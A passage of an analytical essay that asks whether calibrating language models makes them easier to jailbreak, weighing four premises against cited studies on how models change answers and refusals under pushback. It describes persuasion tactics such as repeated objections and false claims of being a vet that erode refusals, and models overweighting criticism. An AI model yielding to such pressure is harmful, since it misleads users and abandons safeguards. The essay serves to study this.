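Someone who admits to being only fairly sure of a position may be easier to persuade than someone who claims to be certain. If language models behave in the same way, calibrating them could make them easier to jailbreak. The argument needs four premises:

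1. Calibration makes the model less confident in its answers.
2. A model that is less confident in an answer gives it up more readily under pushback.
3. A model that is less confident in a refusal also gives that up more readily.
4. Calibrating the model's answers makes it less confident in its refusals.

The first premise is usually true, since most chat models are overconfident. But correcting only the confidence figure that users see would not make a model easier to persuade.

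Probability theory gives some support to the second. If users object to wrong answers four times as often as to right ones, an objection should divide the odds that the answer is right by 4. A model's confidence should then fall from 70% to 37%, but from 99% only to 96%. The less confident model should abandon its answer, and if its 70% was well calibrated, the answer it abandons will usually be wrong.

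An attacker, however, objects whether the answer is right or wrong, so the objection is not evidence about the answer, and neither model should update on it. A model is easy to manipulate when it gives such objections too much weight, which is a separate fault from having low confidence.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that models can both be overconfident and give criticism too much weight. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and strongly resisted changing it. But they also departed from Bayesian updating by giving far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them.

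High confidence gives a model limited protection against persistent pushback. If a model divides its odds by 16 instead of 4 after each objection, one objection takes it from 99% to 86%, and repeating the same objection takes it to 28%. Lowering the initial 99% through calibration would make it give way sooner. Teaching it that a repeated objection adds nothing new would solve the problem without changing its initial confidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues take this kind of approach by training models to accept good persuasion and resist bad persuasion.

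There is only indirect evidence on whether low initial confidence predicts which answers a model gives up. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. This fits the second premise, since models tend to be less sure when they are wrong. Obadinma and Zhu also found that the largest drops in confidence came on questions where the answer changed, and they concluded that models are most vulnerable when they are unsure.

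Comparisons between ways of asking for confidence give less consistent results. On medical exam questions, Llama 3 8B's confidence averaged 87.7% when it answered directly and 58.1% when it rated each step. Replacing words with synonyms changed 10.2% of its right answers in the direct condition and 50.5% in the less confident one, as the premise predicts. Typing errors had the opposite effect, changing 75.0% in the direct condition and 17.4% in the other. The two conditions differ in more than confidence, and editing a question isn't the same as arguing with the model, so these results can't confirm or refute the premise.

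All of this evidence concerns factual answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that persuasive wording can also defeat refusals, but they didn't measure how confident the models were that they should refuse, so the result doesn't show that doubt was the reason. Gondil found that models were worst at predicting refusals that depended on the wording, which suggests that uncertain refusals are less stable, but Gondil didn't argue with the models. A direct test of the third premise would record a model's confidence that it should refuse each request, send it the same arguments every time, and check whether it gave up its less confident refusals more often.

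The fourth premise is the weakest, because doubt about a fact doesn't imply doubt about a rule. In the earlier example of the neighbor's dog, arguing that the estimate of the lethal dose is wrong gives the model no reason to answer.

Facts do matter when they determine whether a rule applies. If the same person claims to be a vet investigating a poisoning, the model may be unsure whether that is true. The effect of this uncertainty depends on what the model does when in doubt. Suppose it should refuse whenever the probability of harm is at least 5%, the threshold in the earlier guard example. Before it should help, a model that puts this probability at 95% would need evidence that divides the odds of harm by 361, while a model that starts at 60% would need evidence that divides them by about 29.

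The less certain model is easier to persuade, but both should refuse at first, and both need strong evidence to reverse that decision. A poisoner can claim to be a vet as easily as a real vet can, so the claim alone should hardly change either model's estimate.
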